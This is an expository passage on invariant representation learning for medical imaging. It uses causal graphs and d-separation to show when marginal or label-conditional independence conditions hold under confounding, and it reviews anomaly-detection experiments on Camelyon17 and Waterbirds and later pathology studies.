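# Independence conditions for invariant representations under confounding

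## Environments, causal graphs and d-separation

Invariant representation learning is a branch of machine learning that aims to build models that work on data from sources not seen in training. The usual method trains the model to make its intermediate summary of each input statistically independent of the source. Whether this removes the source's influence on the summary depends on how the data were generated, and causal graphs are the standard tool for working this out.

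Diabetic retinopathy is a disease in which diabetes damages the blood vessels of the retina. A classifier can estimate the probability of disease from a photograph of the patient's retina. Suppose a company trains the classifier on photographs from three hospitals, and a fourth hospital then starts to use it. The fourth hospital has dimmer rooms and an older camera, and its nurses often skip the eye drops that widen the pupil. The classifier may make more mistakes there because the photographs are different, even though the disease is the same. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, take this example from a real deployment in eleven clinics in Thailand, where performance varied between clinics and the suspected causes included lighting, worn cameras and inconsistent use of drops.

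Here the hospital is the environment, E. The photograph is the input X, and the label Y records whether the patient has retinopathy. The representation φ(X) is a list of numbers that the model computes from the photograph and uses to make its prediction, typically the output of a late layer of a neural network. Lighting, camera wear and eye drops are nuisance factors, Z, which affect how the photograph looks but do not cause the disease. The environment is distinct from the nuisance factors. Every photograph comes with a record of its hospital, but the lighting may be unrecorded, and hospitals also differ in ways that are not nuisances, such as how ill their patients are.

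Broken blood vessels are present whatever the lighting, so they belong to the content part of the photograph, C, while brightness and sharpness belong to the style part, S. The two parts share pixels, and nobody knows the split beforehand. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) prove in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* that the content part is still well defined, at least when the nuisance factor takes discrete values. They show that some variable can be computed from X such that the nuisance factor does not affect a function of X exactly when that function depends on X only through the variable.

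C can be unaffected by E and still depend on it statistically. For example, a hospital with older patients will photograph more broken vessels, even though the hospital does not cause them. Most of the difficulty in the subject comes from this difference between causal effect and statistical dependence.

### Chains, forks and colliders

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, with no route along the arrows that leads back to its start. The direct causes of a variable are its parents. The graph commits its author to a statement about probabilities, the Markov property, which is that the joint distribution breaks up into one factor per variable:

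P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

This property requires a graph that includes every common cause. According to *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025), it holds if each variable is a function of its parents and a noise term, and the noise terms are independent of one another.

We can then tell from the graph alone which variables must be independent, using a rule called d-separation (the d stands for "directional"). The rule is based on how three variables in a row behave.

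In the **chain** A → M → B, the hospital (A) affects the lighting (M), and the lighting affects the brightness of the photograph (B). Suppose 90% of photographs at hospital 1 and 10% at hospital 0 are taken in dim rooms, and a photograph comes out dark with probability 0.9 in a dim room and 0.1 in a bright one.

- Overall, 82% of hospital 1's photographs are dark, against 18% of hospital 0's.
- Among photographs from dim rooms, 90% are dark at either hospital, so conditioning on M removes the dependence.

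In the **fork** A ← M → B, retinopathy (M) causes both broken vessels (A) and blurred vision (B). Suppose half the patients have retinopathy, and each sign appears in 80% of patients with the disease and 20% of those without it, independently of the other sign within each group.

- Overall, 68% of patients with blurred vision have broken vessels, against 32% of patients without it.
- Among the ill, the figure is 80% with or without blurred vision, so conditioning on M again removes the dependence.

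In a **collider**, A → M ← B, A and B both cause M. For example, a photograph comes out dark (M) if the room is dim (A), if the nurse skipped the drops (B), or both. In this example, A and B are independent and each happens half the time.

- Overall, the nurse skipped the drops for 50% of photographs, in dim rooms and bright rooms alike.
- Among dark photographs, the figure is 50% in dim rooms and 100% in bright ones, so conditioning on M creates a dependence that was not there.

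Unlike a chain or fork, a collider blocks a path until it is conditioned on, which people tend to find surprising. Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice's *d-Separation Without Tears* (2000) gives the usual names for this, Berkson's paradox and "explaining away": once the effect is known, finding one cause makes the other less likely. Conditioning on an effect of the collider also makes the causes dependent, but more weakly. Suppose we see a technician's note, "dark" or "not dark", instead of the photograph, and the note is right nine times in ten. Among photographs marked "dark", the nurse skipped the drops for 50% of those from dim rooms and 90% of those from bright ones.

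A path is a sequence of arrows connecting two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A set of conditioned variables blocks a path if it contains at least one non-collider on the path, or if the path has at least one collider such that neither the collider nor any of its descendants is in the set. If the set blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them.

*Learning Causality for Longitudinal Data* (2025) works through a path with all three arrangements on it:

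V₁ → V₂ ← V₃ → V₄ → V₅

Of the eight possible conditioning sets drawn from V₂, V₃ and V₄, only {V₂} leaves the path open. The empty set blocks the path because V₂ is a collider. Conditioning on both V₂ and V₃ opens the path at V₂ but blocks it at V₃, which is a fork. Conditioning on more variables can therefore create dependence as well as remove it, which is why controlling for every available variable is bad advice.

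No rule based on the graph alone could identify more independences than d-separation does. Geiger, Verma and Pearl (2013) state in *d-Separation* that d-separated variables are independent in every distribution that factorises along the graph, and that where d-separation fails, the variables are dependent in at least one such distribution. A particular distribution may still contain extra independences by numerical coincidence, for instance if a cause raises an outcome along one path and lowers it by exactly the same amount along another. Faithfulness is the assumption that no such coincidences occur, which makes d-separation and independence equivalent (*Tensor Network Moral Graph Recovery of Discrete Probability Distributions*, 2026). Deriving an independence from a graph therefore requires only the Markov property, while concluding from an open path that two variables are dependent also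 requires faithfulness.

### Confounding and selection

Two variables can be associated in a data set even though neither causes the other. Veitch and colleagues trace such associations to two mechanisms, both applications of the rules above.

In confounding, an unobserved variable U causes both the environment E and the label Y. Suppose E is the hospital a patient attends, Y is whether the patient has retinopathy, and U is which of two districts the patient lives in. The districts have equal numbers of patients. In the district with the older population, 30% of patients have retinopathy and 80% attend hospital 1; in the younger district, 10% have it and 20% attend hospital 1. The other patients attend hospital 0. Within each district, the rate of retinopathy is the same at both hospitals, but overall it is 26% at hospital 1 and 14% at hospital 0. The path E ← U → Y is a fork, which conditioning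 on U would block, but this is impossible here because nobody recorded the district.

Selection can make E and Y dependent by conditioning on a collider. Suppose each of the two hospitals sees 100 ill and 100 healthy patients, so that E and Y are independent. A research archive keeps all the patients from hospital 1, but only the ill patients and 25 of the healthy ones from hospital 0. In the archive, 50% of hospital 1's patients are ill, compared with 80% of hospital 0's, so E and Y are now dependent. Inclusion in the archive is a common effect of hospital and disease, and anyone who uses the archive has conditioned on it, usually without knowing.

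Either mechanism can lead a classifier to use the style part. If we combine the dim rooms from the chain example with the two districts, hospital 1 has both the darker photographs and the sicker patients. In the pooled data, about 24% of dark photographs come from ill patients, compared with 16% of the others. A model trained only for accuracy will use that difference, and it will make errors in a hospital with dim rooms and healthy patients.

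Diagrams often use the same dashed line for associations due to confounding and those due to selection, although the two affect d-separation differently. Confounding adds a fork to the graph, while selection adds a collider that is already open because the data include only selected samples.

### Three independence conditions

Methods for learning invariant representations mostly enforce one of three statements about φ(X), E and Y.

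The **marginal condition**, φ(X) ⊥ E, requires the representation to have the same distribution in every environment:

P(φ(X) | E = e) = P(φ(X) | E = e′) for all e and e′

Someone who saw only φ(X) could guess the hospital no better than someone who saw nothing of the patient.

The **label-conditional condition**, φ(X) ⊥ E | Y, requires this within each class:

P(φ(X) | Y = y, E = e) = P(φ(X) | Y = y, E = e′) for all y, e and e′

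The distribution of φ(X) among ill patients must be the same at every hospital, and so must the distribution among healthy patients. The overall distribution of φ(X) may still differ between hospitals to the extent that their shares of ill patients differ.

The **sufficiency condition**, Y ⊥ E | φ(X), turns the matter round and asks that the representation mean the same thing everywhere:

P(Y | φ(X) = r, E = e) = P(Y | φ(X) = r, E = e′) for all r, e and e′

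If a given value of φ(X) goes with a 70% chance of disease in one hospital, it must do so in the others.

The three conditions differ. A constant representation, which is the same for every photograph, trivially satisfies the marginal and label-conditional conditions, but it satisfies the sufficiency condition only if the disease is equally common in every environment. A representation that reproduced the label perfectly would satisfy the label-conditional and sufficiency conditions however common the disease is in each environment. Two of the conditions correspond to fairness criteria in machine learning. If a protected attribute such as sex replaces E and the model's prediction replaces φ(X), the marginal condition is demographic parity and the label-conditional condition is equalised odds.

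Wang and Veitch point out that each condition has its own family of training methods, that these families often contradict one another, and that none consistently performs best on benchmarks. Their explanation is that the right condition depends on the causal graph, in particular on whether the label causes the input or the input causes the label.

### From invariance to independence

None of the three conditions means that the environment has no influence on the representation, which is a causal claim with a weaker and a stronger form. The weaker form, interventional invariance, means that setting the environment from outside leaves the distribution of the representation unchanged, P(φ(X) | do(E = e)) = P(φ(X) | do(E = e′)), where "do" marks a value that someone imposes rather than observes. The stronger form, counterfactual invariance, means that φ(X(z)) = φ(X(z′)) for each photograph,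 where X(z) is the photograph the same patient would have given under lighting z. One can define either form for E or for Z.

Counterfactual invariance is the stronger of the two, since a representation that does not change for any patient also has an unchanged distribution. It cannot be tested directly. Dawid (2014), in *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective*, explains that we cannot observe one unit's responses to two different treatments together. Many joint distributions of those responses fit the same distribution under each treatment, so no amount of data can determine which one is correct.

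The independence conditions, by contrast, involve only quantities in an ordinary data set. The standard argument connects them to invariance in four steps.

1. Draw the causal graph. For the retinal photographs, with no confounding or selection, let it be Y → C, Y → S and E → Z → S.
2. Observe that an invariant representation is a function of the content part alone, φ(X) = g(C) for some g.
3. Use d-separation to find an independence between C and E. The only path between them is C ← Y → S ← Z ← E. It has a collider at S, and with nothing in the conditioning set the collider blocks it. So C ⊥ E.
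4. Conclude that φ(X), as a function of C, inherits the independence: φ(X) ⊥ E.

Add a common cause of hospital and disease to the graph, and step 3 no longer gives the same answer.

The second step deserves a closer look than it usually gets. For counterfactual invariance it is a theorem, the result of Veitch and colleagues on the content part. Carvalho, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shifts*, define invariance by intervention, and there the step enters as an assumption, for which they refer back to Veitch and colleagues. (They also write Z for the representation rather than for the nuisance factor, and Xₐ and Xₑ for content and style.)

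The inheritance in step 4 takes two lines to prove. Let A be any set of values of the representation, and let A′ be the set of values c of the content part for which g(c) lies in A. Then "φ(X) is in A" and "C is in A′" are the same event, and if C ⊥ E | Y,

P(φ(X) ∈ A, E = e | Y) = P(C ∈ A′, E = e | Y) = P(C ∈ A′ | Y) × P(E = e | Y)

= P(φ(X) ∈ A | Y) × P(E = e | Y).

The same proof, with Y removed throughout, works for the marginal condition. Dawid lists the property, under the name "decomposition", among the axioms of conditional independence. *Optimal Nonlinear Prediction of Random Fields on Networks* derives it from the fact that conditional mutual information is never negative.

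The proof does not cover the sufficiency condition, Y ⊥ E | C. Here C is the conditioning variable, and replacing it with g(C) can discard the information that made Y and E independent. For example, the constant representation is a function of C, but it fails the condition whenever the hospitals have different rates of disease. φ(X) satisfies the sufficiency condition if C does and φ(X) keeps all the information in C that is relevant to the label.

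The argument shows that if φ is invariant, then the independence condition holds. Training enforces this condition because it is measurable, but a representation that satisfies it may not be invariant. Wang and Veitch describe this as a relaxation. Ideally, one would search the invariant representations for the one that best predicts the label. Since nobody can identify that set, one searches the larger set of representations that satisfy the independence condition, which includes all the invariant ones. This makes sense only if the graph implies the condition. Enforcing the wrong condition can exclude good invariant representations from the search, and it may even increase the model's reliance on the nuisance factor.

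### Enforcing a condition during training

To push a model towards independence, one needs a number that measures how far two distributions are apart and that can be estimated from samples. A common choice is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, developed for deciding whether two samples come from the same distribution. They define it as the largest difference between the two distributions' averages that any function from a fixed class of smooth functions can show. In practice a kernel k(a, b) specifies the class. A kernel is a measure of similarity, such as the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖a − b‖²/2σ²), which equals 1 when a and b coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The square of the MMD is then

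MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(a, a′)] − 2 E[k(a, b)] + E[k(b, b′)]

with a and a′ drawn independently from P, b and b′ drawn independently from Q, and E here standing for the expected value. It compares similarity within each distribution to similarity across the two.

If a representation takes only the values 0 and 1, and equals 1 with probability p in one hospital and q in the other, the Gaussian kernel with σ = 1 gives a squared MMD of about 0.79 × (p − q)². This is 0.07 for p = 0.8 and q = 0.5, and zero only when p = q. More generally, a kernel is called "characteristic" if the MMD is zero if and only if the two distributions are equal, and the Gaussian kernel has this property. A kernel that is not characteristic can miss differences. Gretton and colleagues mention the polynomial kernel of degree two, which cannot distinguish two distributions that have the same mean and variance but differently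 heavy tails.

Veitch and colleagues give the penalties for a nuisance factor with two values. With the environment in its place, and any number of environments, they become

marginal penalty = Σ₍ₑ,ₑ′₎ MMD( P(φ(X) | E = e), P(φ(X) | E = e′) )

label-conditional penalty = Σᵧ Σ₍ₑ,ₑ′₎ MMD( P(φ(X) | E = e, Y = y), P(φ(X) | E = e′, Y = y) )

where the sums run over pairs of different environments and, in the label-conditional version, over classes as well. With a characteristic kernel each penalty is zero exactly when its condition holds. Training then minimises

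prediction loss + λ × penalty

with λ ≥ 0 chosen by the developer. At each step the program takes a small batch of examples, sorts their representations by hospital, or by hospital and class, estimates the MMD between the groups, and adjusts the network's weights so as to lower the total. Other ways of measuring dependence would serve as well, for example a second network that tries to guess the hospital from φ(X) while the first learns to defeat it.

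The estimate replaces each expected value with an average over pairs of examples. *Finite-Sample Unbiased Variance of MMD under Unbalanced Sampling* (2026) gives an unbiased form for groups of unequal size, which are normal when hospitals differ in size. This form never pairs an example with itself, so every group needs at least two members. The marginal penalty meets this requirement easily, but the label-conditional penalty divides the same batch into more groups, and for a rare disease a batch may contain only one ill patient from a small hospital, or none.

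The sufficiency condition is harder to fit into this scheme because it conditions on φ(X), which is usually continuous and so provides no ready groups to compare. Wang and Veitch consider invariant risk minimisation a relaxation of this condition for some causal graphs. The method requires only that the same predictor on top of φ(X) be optimal in every environment.

λ still has to be chosen by trial and error. When λ is zero, the model can use brightness as a clue. When λ is very large, training may lower the total by mapping every photograph to nearly the same point, which brings either penalty close to zero but removes the information the classifier needs.

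## Tumour images from several hospitals: deriving the two conditions

An anomaly detector learns what normal examples look like and flags anything that looks different. Carvalho and colleagues train such detectors on microscope images of lymph-node tissue from several hospitals. All the training images show tissue without tumour, while the test images show tissue with and without tumour, some of it from hospitals not used in training. Each hospital stains and scans its slides differently. Because every training image is normal, a detector can treat any feature they share, including one laboratory's shade of stain, as part of being normal. It may then flag healthy tissue from another hospital just because its stain is paler.

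The environment E is again the hospital, and the label Y (W in the paper) is 1 for tumour and 0 for normal tissue. The content part C is whatever in the image distinguishes tumour from normal tissue, and the style part S covers the effects of staining and scanning.

A detector can be invariant and still miss anomalies, as a toy example from the paper shows. Each object consists of three numbers. The third is the environment, and the object is normal if the first two are equal. An encoder that keeps only the first number ignores the environment, but it gives the normal object (1, 1, 1) and the anomaly (1, 2, 1) the same representation. An encoder that keeps all three numbers can detect the anomaly but also reacts to the environment, so the right encoder keeps only the first two.

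### Every path between the content and the hospital

In the unconfounded graph, the label causes both parts of the image (Y → C and Y → S), and the hospital causes the style part (E → S). The encoder computes the representation from the whole image, which adds the edges C → φ(X) and S → φ(X).

The confounded graph has one more variable, U, with arrows to both the label and the hospital. U might be the age of the local population, as in the earlier example of the two districts. Carvalho and colleagues mention age and patients' other illnesses.

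The unconfounded graph has two paths between C and E, and the confounded graph has four:

| Path | Graph | Conditioning on nothing | Conditioning on Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| C ← Y → S ← E | both | blocked by the collider S | blocked by Y and by S |
| C → φ(X) ← S ← E | both | blocked by the collider φ(X) | blocked by φ(X) |
| C ← Y ← U → E | confounded | open | blocked by Y |
| C → φ(X) ← S ← Y ← U → E | confounded | blocked by φ(X) | blocked by φ(X) and by Y |

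Conditioning on Y does not open either collider, because Y is a cause of S and φ(X), not a descendant of them. The published proof omits the last path in the table, but this does not affect the result because that path is blocked.

Without a confounder, then, C ⊥ E. With a confounder, the path through U is open until we condition on the label, so d-separation gives only C ⊥ E | Y. If the representation is a function of C, it satisfies the same independences. This gives the paper's theorem that an invariant representation satisfies the marginal condition when the label and hospital have no common cause, and the label-conditional condition when they do.

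Suppose 40% of one hospital's images and 10% of another's show tumour, because the hospitals serve different populations. Let C record whether the cell nuclei are crowded, as they are in 90% of tumour images and 10% of normal ones at both hospitals. Crowded nuclei then appear in 42% of the first hospital's images (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1) and 18% of the second's. A representation that records only crowding does not depend on the stain, yet it violates the marginal condition because these two rates differ. It satisfies the label-conditional condition because the rates within each class, 90% and 10%, are the same at both hospitals. A marginal penalty would push training away from this representation and lead to more errors.

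### Why the label-conditional condition is the safer choice

The theorem assigns one condition to each graph, but the last column of the table shows that conditioning on Y blocks every path in both graphs. So the label-conditional condition holds whether or not there is a confounder, and a developer who enforces it does not need to know which graph is right.

It also holds in some graphs that the paper does not draw. Veitch and colleagues prove it for anti-causal data in general, including data subject to selection. If an archive's decision to keep an image depends on the hospital and the diagnosis, the new path is C ← Y → inclusion ← E, and conditioning on Y blocks it even though selection opens the collider. Wang, Nguyen and Sabuncu (2023), in *Learning Invariant Representations with a Nonparametric Nadaraya-Watson Head*, draw an arrow from hospital to label, because a disease may be more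 common at one hospital than another. This adds the path C ← Y ← E, which conditioning on Y also blocks.

Where the marginal condition does hold, the label-conditional condition includes it. In the unconfounded graph the label is independent of the hospital, so for any value r of the representation

P(φ(X) = r | E = e) = Σᵧ P(φ(X) = r | Y = y, E = e) × P(Y = y | E = e)

= Σᵧ P(φ(X) = r | Y = y) × P(Y = y) = P(φ(X) = r).

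The second line uses the label-conditional condition for the first factor and Y ⊥ E for the second. Wang and colleagues point out that drawing the same number of examples of each class from every hospital produces Y ⊥ E artificially. In the balanced data, the label-conditional condition implies the marginal one even if the original data were confounded.

The converse is false. Suppose half the images at each of two hospitals show tumour, and nuclei are crowded in 80% of tumour images and 20% of normal ones. One hospital stains all its slides dark and the other stains them all pale. Let φ(X) be 1 if the nuclei are crowded and the stain is pale, or if they are not crowded and the stain is dark, and 0 otherwise. At the pale hospital, φ(X) is 1 for 80% of tumour images and 20% of normal ones, and at the dark hospital these percentages are reversed. It is therefore 1 for half the images at each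 hospital, so the marginal penalty is zero. But a classifier that predicts tumour when φ(X) is 1 is right 80% of the time at the pale hospital and 20% of the time at the dark one. The label-conditional penalty is large for this representation and would discourage it.

The label-conditional condition has a further advantage after training. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) prove that a model which satisfies this condition continues to do so when disease rates change, provided that the images within each class stay the same. The marginal condition has no such guarantee. They write about groups of patients, but the proof also applies to hospitals. For a fixed model, the distribution of φ(X) within a class depends only on the images in that class, whereas its overall distribution is a mixture weighted by the disease rate. If a quarter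 of the images at both hospitals show tumour, crowded nuclei (at the earlier rates of 90% and 10%) appear in 30% of images at each. If the share of tumour images at one hospital then rises to half, crowded nuclei appear in 50% of its images, and the marginal condition fails even though the model and the images within each class have stayed the same.

All of this depends on the label causing the image. But labels often record a doctor's diagnosis, and hospitals may use different criteria, as in the example of diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays in Slavutsky and Blei (2026), *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*. The label is then an effect of both the pathology and the hospital, C → Y ← E, and conditioning on this collider creates a dependence between content and hospital. Conditioning on the label also does not help if a confounder affects the content directly,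 C ← U → E, for example if age changes the appearance of normal tissue. The paper's verbal definition of U, as the factors that produce correlations between content and style, covers that case, but its graph and theorem do not.

### Must an invariant encoder be a function of the content?

The theorem's proof assumes that an invariant representation depends on the image only through C. Veitch and colleagues' theorem justifies this assumption for counterfactual invariance, but Carvalho and colleagues use interventional invariance, which they define in two versions. The first requires the distribution of φ(X) to stay the same when someone sets the hospital (a domain shift), and the second requires it to stay the same when someone sets the style part directly (a covariate shift).

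The representation that combines crowding and stain shows that these definitions are too weak for the proof. Nuclei are crowded in half of all images. Setting the stain to pale in every image makes φ(X) equal 1 in exactly the crowded half, and setting it to dark makes φ(X) equal 1 in the other half. Setting the hospital has the same effect, because the hospital determines the stain. The distribution of φ(X) is therefore the same under every intervention, so φ(X) counts as invariant under both definitions even though it depends on the stain.

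This affects only the half of the theorem that covers confounding. Without confounding, nothing in the graph causes E, so observing a hospital and setting it are equivalent. An unchanged distribution under intervention is then the marginal condition, and no assumption about C is necessary. With confounding, the theorem requires φ(X) ⊥ E | Y, which the combined representation violates because, among tumours, it equals 1 in 80% of images at one hospital and 20% at the other. The second half of the theorem is therefore false under the paper's definition of invariance, unless one also assumes that the encoder uses only C. The simplest fix is to require counterfactual invariance. Restaining a slide would change its value of φ(X), so the combined representation would no longer count as invariant.

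### A penalty that covers one class

The full label-conditional penalty compares hospitals within each class, but an anomaly detector has no tumour images to train on. Carvalho and colleagues keep only the part they can compute:

one-class penalty = Σ₍ₑ,ₑ′₎ MMD( P(φ(X) | Y = 0, E = e), P(φ(X) | Y = 0, E = e′) )

Partial conditional invariant regularisation (PCIR) is "conditional" because it compares images with the same label, and "partial" because it leaves out the other label.

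If every training image is normal (Y = 0), the marginal penalty equals the label-conditional one, because the distribution of φ(X) at each hospital is its distribution among that hospital's normal images. Training only on normal images conditions on the label, which closes the path through the confounder. The developer therefore gets a condition that is valid in both graphs without having to choose. Experiments on such data can test whether the penalty helps, but not whether the label-conditional condition is better than the marginal one.

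Because the training data contain no tumour images, the penalty can miss a feature's dependence on the hospital. Suppose φ(X) is 1 if the image shows crowded nuclei and a dark stain, and 0 otherwise. For simplicity, assume that nuclei are crowded in every tumour and in no normal tissue. Then φ(X) is 0 for normal images at every hospital, and the penalty is zero. Now suppose one hospital stains 90% of its slides dark and another 10%. A detector that flags images with φ(X) = 1 raises no false alarms at either hospital, but it finds 90% of tumours at the first and only 10% at the second. Training would not reveal this difference, because φ(X) is 0 for every training image.

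Carvalho and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty omits a class. They conjecture that one class is enough when the label does not influence the style part (no arrow Y → S). Their example is a set of handwritten digits in which one digit counts as normal and the background colour depends on the environment. They argue that a network that learns to ignore the background behind the normal digit should also ignore it behind the other digits.

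As a general statement the conjecture is false. In the example with crowded nuclei and dark stain, the stain depends only on the hospital, so there is no arrow from label to style, yet the representation varies with the hospital among tumours. What the conjecture lacks is an assumption about the encoder. It does hold, for instance, if the representation is a sum a(C) + b(S) in which a(C) is bounded:

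1. Among normal images, a(C) has the same distribution at every hospital and is independent of b(S).
2. If the penalty is zero, the sum also has the same distribution at every hospital. Adding the same independent, bounded quantity to two different distributions never makes them equal, so b(S) must have the same distribution at every hospital.
3. If the label does not affect the style part, b(S) has this distribution among tumours as well, and so the whole representation is equally distributed across hospitals in that class too.

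The third step fails when the label affects style, as it may in hospital images. Wang and colleagues include the arrow Y → S in their graph because doctors may be more likely to mark an image that shows disease, or to stain it in a particular way.

### The experiments

The tissue images come from Camelyon17, a collection of 96 × 96 pixel patches from lymph-node slides at five hospitals. The patients may have breast cancer that has spread. The hospitals differ mainly in staining, but also in scanning procedures and patient populations. Carvalho and colleagues trained on about 151,000 images from three hospitals and tested on the other two. In a second arrangement, they trained on about 101,000 images from two hospitals and tested on the other three.

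The second data set, Waterbirds, contains photographs of birds against water or land backgrounds. Water birds were the normal class and land birds the anomaly. In training, 3,498 of the water birds appeared over land and only 184 over water, so a detector could learn to treat a land background as normal. The out-of-distribution test used only photographs with water backgrounds.

They added the penalty to six existing detectors. STFPM and Reverse Distillation train one network to reproduce another's features on normal images, and treat a poor match as a sign of an anomaly. CFA measures how far an image lies from clusters of normal features. MeanShift and CSI use contrastive learning, in which a network learns to place some images close together and others far apart. Red PANDA is the only one designed to remove a labelled nuisance factor.

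The measure is AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen anomaly a higher score than a randomly chosen normal image, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Each result is the average of five runs with different random seeds. The table gives the results without and with the penalty, for the setup with three training hospitals and for Waterbirds.

| Detector | First unseen hospital | Second unseen hospital | Waterbirds, water background |
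|---|---|---|---|
| STFPM | 0.771 → 0.782 | 0.735 → 0.759 | 0.630 → 0.698 |
| Reverse Distillation | 0.707 → 0.714 | 0.710 → 0.715 | 0.617 → 0.723 |
| CFA | 0.559 → 0.561 | 0.643 → 0.644 | 0.705 → 0.759 |
| MeanShift | 0.739 → 0.747 | 0.690 → 0.731 | 0.629 → 0.726 |
| CSI | 0.571 → 0.624 | 0.541 → 0.611 | 0.626 → 0.674 |
| Red PANDA | 0.751 → 0.770 | 0.641 → 0.751 | 0.691 → 0.721 |

Every average rose, but the gains on the tissue images varied widely around a median of about 0.015. Red PANDA gained 0.110 at one unseen hospital, while CFA gained at most 0.002. The gains of CFA and Reverse Distillation were smaller than the variation between seeds. The gains on Waterbirds were larger and more even, from 0.030 to 0.106. This fits the theory, since the background in Waterbirds is a single, clearly separate style feature, while hospitals differ in many ways at once.

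Performance also improved on data from the training environments. For example, Red PANDA went from 0.651 to 0.761 at one of the three training hospitals, and Reverse Distillation from 0.673 to 0.734 on birds over land. Carvalho and colleagues found this surprising, and suggest that the penalty also makes detectors less sensitive to noise. Some of the improvement at unseen hospitals may therefore come from better detection in general rather than from invariance. The two effects can be partly separated on Waterbirds, where Reverse Distillation's gap between land and water backgrounds shrank from 0.056 to 0.011, which a uniform improvement would not explain.

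A further test used pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) with hue, texture, lightness and position altered one after another. With all four altered, the penalty raised MeanShift's score from 0.643 to 0.703. On unaltered pictures, three of the five detectors did slightly worse with the penalty.

The paper reports identical numbers for Camelyon17 with two training hospitals and for handwritten digits, so at least one of those tables is wrong. The digit table is more likely to be wrong because it includes results for CFA, which Carvalho and colleagues could not get to work on the digit images.

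Performance rose with the penalty weight λ up to a point and then fell. Among values from 0.001 to 100, the best for the tissue images was between 1 and 100, depending on the detector. In a separate illustration with the digits 4 and 9 on three background colours, a weight of zero left the colours in separate clusters, a weight of 5 mixed the colours while keeping the digits apart, and a weight of 150 mixed both colours and digits.

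### Results in medical imaging since then

Large general-purpose networks still have this problem. *Pathology foundation models* are networks trained on large numbers of tissue images, and other developers use their representations for their own tasks. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) evaluates ten of these models and finds that they all strongly encode the hospital an image came from. The hospital was easier to predict from the representation than the type of cancer. When classifiers built on these models made mistakes, the cause was often other images from the same hospital that showed a different cancer.

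Further training can remove much of this information. *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models* (2025) reports that an adversarial penalty, the method with two competing networks mentioned earlier, made the hospital harder to recover. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) retrained ten foundation models to be less sensitive to scanners and stains. For one of these models, Phikon-v2, they clustered tissue images from the Camelyon collections by their representations and measured how well the clusters matched the hospitals and the presence of tumour, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Retraining lowered agreement with the hospitals from 0.46 to 0.01 and raised agreement with tumour from 0.00 to 0.67, even though it used no images from those five hospitals.

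Filiot and colleagues saw no overall trade-off between robustness and performance on other tasks across the ten models. A representation can therefore lose most of its information about the hospital and become more useful. However, clusters that mix the hospitals do not show that the representation is independent of the hospital, either overall or within each class, so the result does not favour one condition over the other.

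Parikh and colleagues compared the two conditions directly by training classifiers on chest X-rays, with patients' sex in place of the hospital. They removed half of the positive images of women, so that the disease rates of the sexes differed. For oedema (fluid in the lungs), the gap in error rates between the sexes was 0.10 with ordinary training, 0.05 with the marginal condition and 0.02 with the label-conditional condition. For an enlarged heart, the gaps were 0.09, 0.05 and 0.01. Either condition lowered AUROC by only about 0.01. The label-conditional condition gave more equal error rates, as expected, since it is the only one of the two that implies equal error rates.

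None of their methods achieved exact independence. For oedema, a separate classifier could recover the patient's sex from the ordinary representation with an AUROC of 0.98, and after training with either condition the AUROC was still about 0.6. These effects may differ in size when the confounder is the hospital, because sex affects anatomy and the hospital does not.

Whether invariance improves prediction is less settled. *Causal Representation Learning with Observational Grouping for CXR Classification* (2025) reports that chest X-ray classifiers trained with an invariance loss consistently outperformed the same classifiers trained without it, both within and across data sets. But Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, proved that such methods have fundamental limits when the test data come from the same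 distribution as the training data. This does not necessarily conflict with the gains that anomaly detectors made at their training hospitals. A detector trains without tumour labels, so its training loss does not measure how well it finds tumours, which leaves more scope for a penalty to improve detection.

Ordinary classifiers, which do train on tumour labels, had modest results on Camelyon17 in 2023. Wang and colleagues list an accuracy at an unseen hospital of 70.3% for plain training, 70.9% for invariant risk minimisation and 72.4% for CORAL, which matches the correlations between features across hospitals. The standard deviations between runs were 4 to 7 percentage points, so these differences could be due to chance. CLOvE, which requires a model's predicted probabilities to be accurate in every environment, reached 79.9%.

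Two papers from 2026 argue that discarding everything the hospital influences is the wrong aim. Diaz, Golland and colleagues (2026), in *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization*, start from the unconfounded graph, in which the label Y causes both the stable part of the image, C, and the unstable part, S. Because Y causes S, S carries information about the label that C lacks, so a model that uses only C cannot do as well in any given hospital as the best model that uses both. In their experiments on segmentation (outlining an organ or lesion in a scan), training on stable features alone did no better than training on the raw image with strong augmentation (random alterations of the training images). Their own method gives the network both the stable features and the raw image, and hides a random selection of these inputs at each training step so that the network cannot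 rely on the raw image alone.

Slavutsky and Blei model the hospital's effect instead of removing it. They add a random shift to the model's score for each hospital, drawn from a normal distribution whose spread they estimate from the data. A new hospital's shift is unknown, so they average over its possible values. On unseen Camelyon17 hospitals, this method performed better than plain training and three invariance methods, including invariant risk minimisation and CLOvE. Those three methods aim at a stable relation between representation and label, as in the sufficiency condition, so the comparison does not show how a label-conditional penalty would have performed.

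## Hospitals with unequal disease rates: what the marginal condition costs

When a confounder links the label to the hospital, the content part satisfies the label-conditional condition but not the marginal one. A developer can still enforce the marginal condition, as one of the best-known training methods in the field does. Enforcing it causes extra prediction errors, and their minimum depends only on the hospitals' disease rates.

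### A minimum error from the disease rates

Suppose 10% of patients at one hospital and 50% at another are ill, and the content part identifies exactly who is ill. A classifier reads φ(X) and predicts "ill" or "healthy". If φ(X) ⊥ E, the prediction is also independent of the hospital, because it is a function of φ(X). The classifier therefore predicts disease for the same share p of patients at both hospitals.

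At each hospital,

p − disease rate = false alarms − missed cases

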